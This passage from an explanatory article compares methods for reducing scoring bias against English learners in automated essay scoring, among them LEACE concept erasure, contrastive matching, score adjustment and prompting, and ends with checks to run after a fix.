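The researchers also tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays. They wanted to keep features that predict a collapsed lung but hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier ranked a random image with a tube above a random one without 87% of the time before LEACE and 77% after, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, a linear model's ability to detect a collapsed lung fell from 91% to 73%.

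He and colleagues then changed the method to erase only the average differences between patients with the same diagnosis. This version hid the tube about as well as LEACE did within each diagnosis (77%), and detection of a collapsed lung recovered to 87%. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement in their biography test, training each gender classifier on people in a single profession.

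For essays, a developer would remove the average difference in features between learners and other students whose essays got the same human score. This fits the goal of equal scores for equal quality much better than equalizing the groups' averages does. But the method would need enough learners at every score, and very few may have a 6. With the X-rays, it had only about 100 images of the rarest combination from which to estimate a direction among 768 features. Because human scores are noisy, the method would also erase some real differences in quality.

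### Training on matched essays from different groups

*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) presents the one recent method designed specifically for essay scoring. The method trains a scorer to give similar features to equally good essays by learners and native speakers, rather than trying to remove group information.

The training uses sets of three essays. The first is an anchor, A. The second, P, is by someone from the other group and has nearly the same human score, within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third, N, can come from either group but has a score at least 0.20 away. If d is the distance between two essays' features, the loss for each set is

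loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + 1)

The loss is zero only when the anchor is closer to P than to N by at least 1. If P is 2.0 away and N is 2.4 away, the loss is 0.6. Training then pulls P closer or pushes N further away. Each group's essays serve as anchors. After this stage, the researchers attach a new scoring layer and train it on the human scores.

The comparison of methods used essays with a human score above 0.8, the range where the ordinary scorer underrated learners most. The gap is the average scoring error for native speakers minus the average for learners.

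| Method | Gap above 0.8 | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.103 | .728 |
| Giving learners' essays more weight | 0.094 | .732 |
| Adversarial training | 0.071 | .701 |
| Matching with anchors from one group only | 0.081 | .741 |
| Matching with anchors from both groups | 0.062 | .756 |

Matching reduced the gap by about 40% and improved agreement with human raters. Adversarial training also reduced the gap, but it lowered agreement. The remaining gap is about 0.3 points on a six-point scale. Some of it may come from noise in the human scores, which creates a gap even for a fair scorer.

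These results are hard to interpret because Fan and Yun combined two different datasets. About one in seven writers in ASAP 2.0 was an English learner, while every writer in ELLIPSE was one. Raters scored argument essays from 1 to 6 in ASAP 2.0 and proficiency in English from 1 to 5 in ELLIPSE. Rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 puts them on the same range, but they still measure different things. An essay with a top score in ELLIPSE has excellent English for a learner's essay, but it may not earn a 6 as an argument.

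Many of the high-scoring learners probably come from ELLIPSE, while all the native speakers come from ASAP 2.0. The gap may therefore partly reflect differences between the two tests, and the improvement may come from a scorer that handles the two scales more consistently. Reporting the gap for ASAP 2.0 alone would show how much of it remains when every essay is scored with the same rubric.

The matching may also have worked differently from the description. If the lowest score on each scale became 0 and the highest became 1, an ASAP 2.0 essay and an ELLIPSE essay could be within 0.02 of each other only if both had the lowest score or both had the highest. At all other scores, a learner's match would have to come from within ASAP 2.0. The paper doesn't explain how it rescaled the scores.

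Fan and Yun argue that the new scorer stopped mistaking complex sentences for errors. Their evidence is 214 learners' essays that the ordinary scorer had underrated and the new one scored higher. These had longer sentences and fewer grammar mistakes than the average learner's essay. But essays that deserve high scores would tend to differ from the average in both ways, whichever scorer was used. Comparing the 214 essays with equally good ones that the ordinary scorer had rated correctly would be more informative.

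The researchers also didn't train a classifier to predict the group from the new features, so it is unknown whether matching hid the group. They weren't trying to hide it, and a scorer can be fair without doing so. But the gap is their only evidence of fairness, and they report it only for scores above 0.7. Matching also lowered scores overall by about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.15 points out of six, which would matter to a student near a pass mark in any group.

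### Adjusting scores by group afterwards

The simplest way to close a gap is to adjust the scorer's output without changing the scorer itself. If learners' scores are 0.2 points too low on average, the examiner adds 0.2 points to every learner's score. This needs no access to the model and works with any scorer.

It is also the most contested method, and the legal risk of giving students different scores because of their race is only part of the reason. An adjustment corrects the group's average without correcting the individual errors behind it. Consider again the scorer that deducts half a point from anyone it suspects of being a learner, and suspects 60% of learners and 20% of other students. The gap this creates is 0.2 points. After the examiner adds 0.2 to every learner's score, the results are:

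| Student | Share of the group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, suspected | 60% | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Learner, not suspected | 40% | 0 | +0.2 |
| Other student, suspected | 20% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Other student, not suspected | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Both groups now have an average error of −0.1, so the gap is gone. But most learners are still underrated, the rest get points they didn't earn, and native speakers mistaken for learners get no help.

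The size of the adjustment is another source of error. In the earlier example, the scorer treated essays of equal true quality alike, but noise in the human scores still produced an apparent gap of 0.16 points. Adjusting the scores to remove that gap would make the scorer unfair.

Applying the adjustment to the features instead of the scores doesn't avoid these problems. He and colleagues tested a published method that subtracts the part of each image's features that group membership predicts. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the chest tube was easier to detect from the adjusted features than from the original ones. The difference that the method subtracted came mostly from the diagnosis, so subtracting it created a new difference between patients with the same diagnosis.

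Supporters of adjustment can argue that a known penalty shouldn't stay in place while developers look for a better solution. This argument is reasonable for a temporary correction based on a well-measured gap, but having a person rescore the affected essays would also correct individual errors. If a scorer is too harsh on everyone, moving all the scores or cut points by the same amount is much less controversial because it doesn't depend on who the student is.

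### When the model can only be instructed

A school that scores essays by giving GPT-4o a rubric can't use most of these methods.

| Method | What the developer must be able to change | Whose group must be known |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing or synthetic essays | the training essays | training writers |
| Adversarial training | the training process | training writers |
| Erasure | the internal features | writers of the essays used to fit it |
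| Contrastive matching | the training process | training writers |
| Score adjustment | only the scores | every student |

Some companies let customers train a hosted model on their own examples, which allows rebalancing but not erasure. An openly available model such as Gemma 3 allows all of these methods, if the school or its supplier has the expertise.

If a model scores essays from an instruction alone, the nearest equivalent to rebalancing is to choose example essays from several groups, but none of the studies described here tested whether that reduces a gap. Asking the model to be neutral is unlikely to hide the group. When Liu and colleagues added a request for demographic neutrality to their instruction, a nonlinear classifier could still predict the patient's race 23.3% of the time, compared with 23.6% without the request. As a side effect, 46% of the summaries now contained words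 such as "race" or "racial identity".

A school in this position is mostly limited to changing what the model receives, adjusting all scores in the same way, and sending doubtful essays to a human rater. If a large penalty remains, the school may have to choose another scorer.

### Checks after any fix

A developer should test the changed scorer as if it were new, on essays that played no part in making or choosing the fix.

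If the fix was meant to hide the group, the developer should first train a nonlinear probe from scratch on the changed features. The adversary used in training is not a substitute, as Elazar and Goldberg's result shows. Neither is a linear probe after LEACE, because it is certain to fail on the essays used to fit the method. The developer should also run the nonlinear probe separately on essays with each human score. In the X-ray study, the release passed both of the usual checks on the whole population, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The developer also needs to repeat the paired-essay test to find out whether the scorer uses what a probe detects.

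The developer should next measure the conditional score gap, corrected for rating noise, on the same essays before and after the fix. The measurement should cover the whole scale, since a fix that helps strong learners could harm weak ones.

A report of the gap between groups also has to give the scorer's accuracy within each group. Suppose a fix reduces the gap from 0.20 to 0.05 points, but QWK for learners drops from .75 to .60. The scorer has become fairer on average by getting worse at telling learners' good essays from their poor ones, and the overall QWK might barely change.

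Finally, the developer should repeat the checks on a writing task that was not used to develop the scorer or the fix. A direction that separates learners from other students in essays on distance learning may partly reflect that topic, so removing it might do nothing for essays on summer projects. LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the essays used to fit it. According to He and colleagues, the squared difference that remains between the groups' averages on new data grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of essays used for fitting. With 768 features, that ratio is 0.77 for 1,000 essays and 0.04 for 20,000. A developer with essays from 15 tasks can fit the method on 14, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each task has been left out once.
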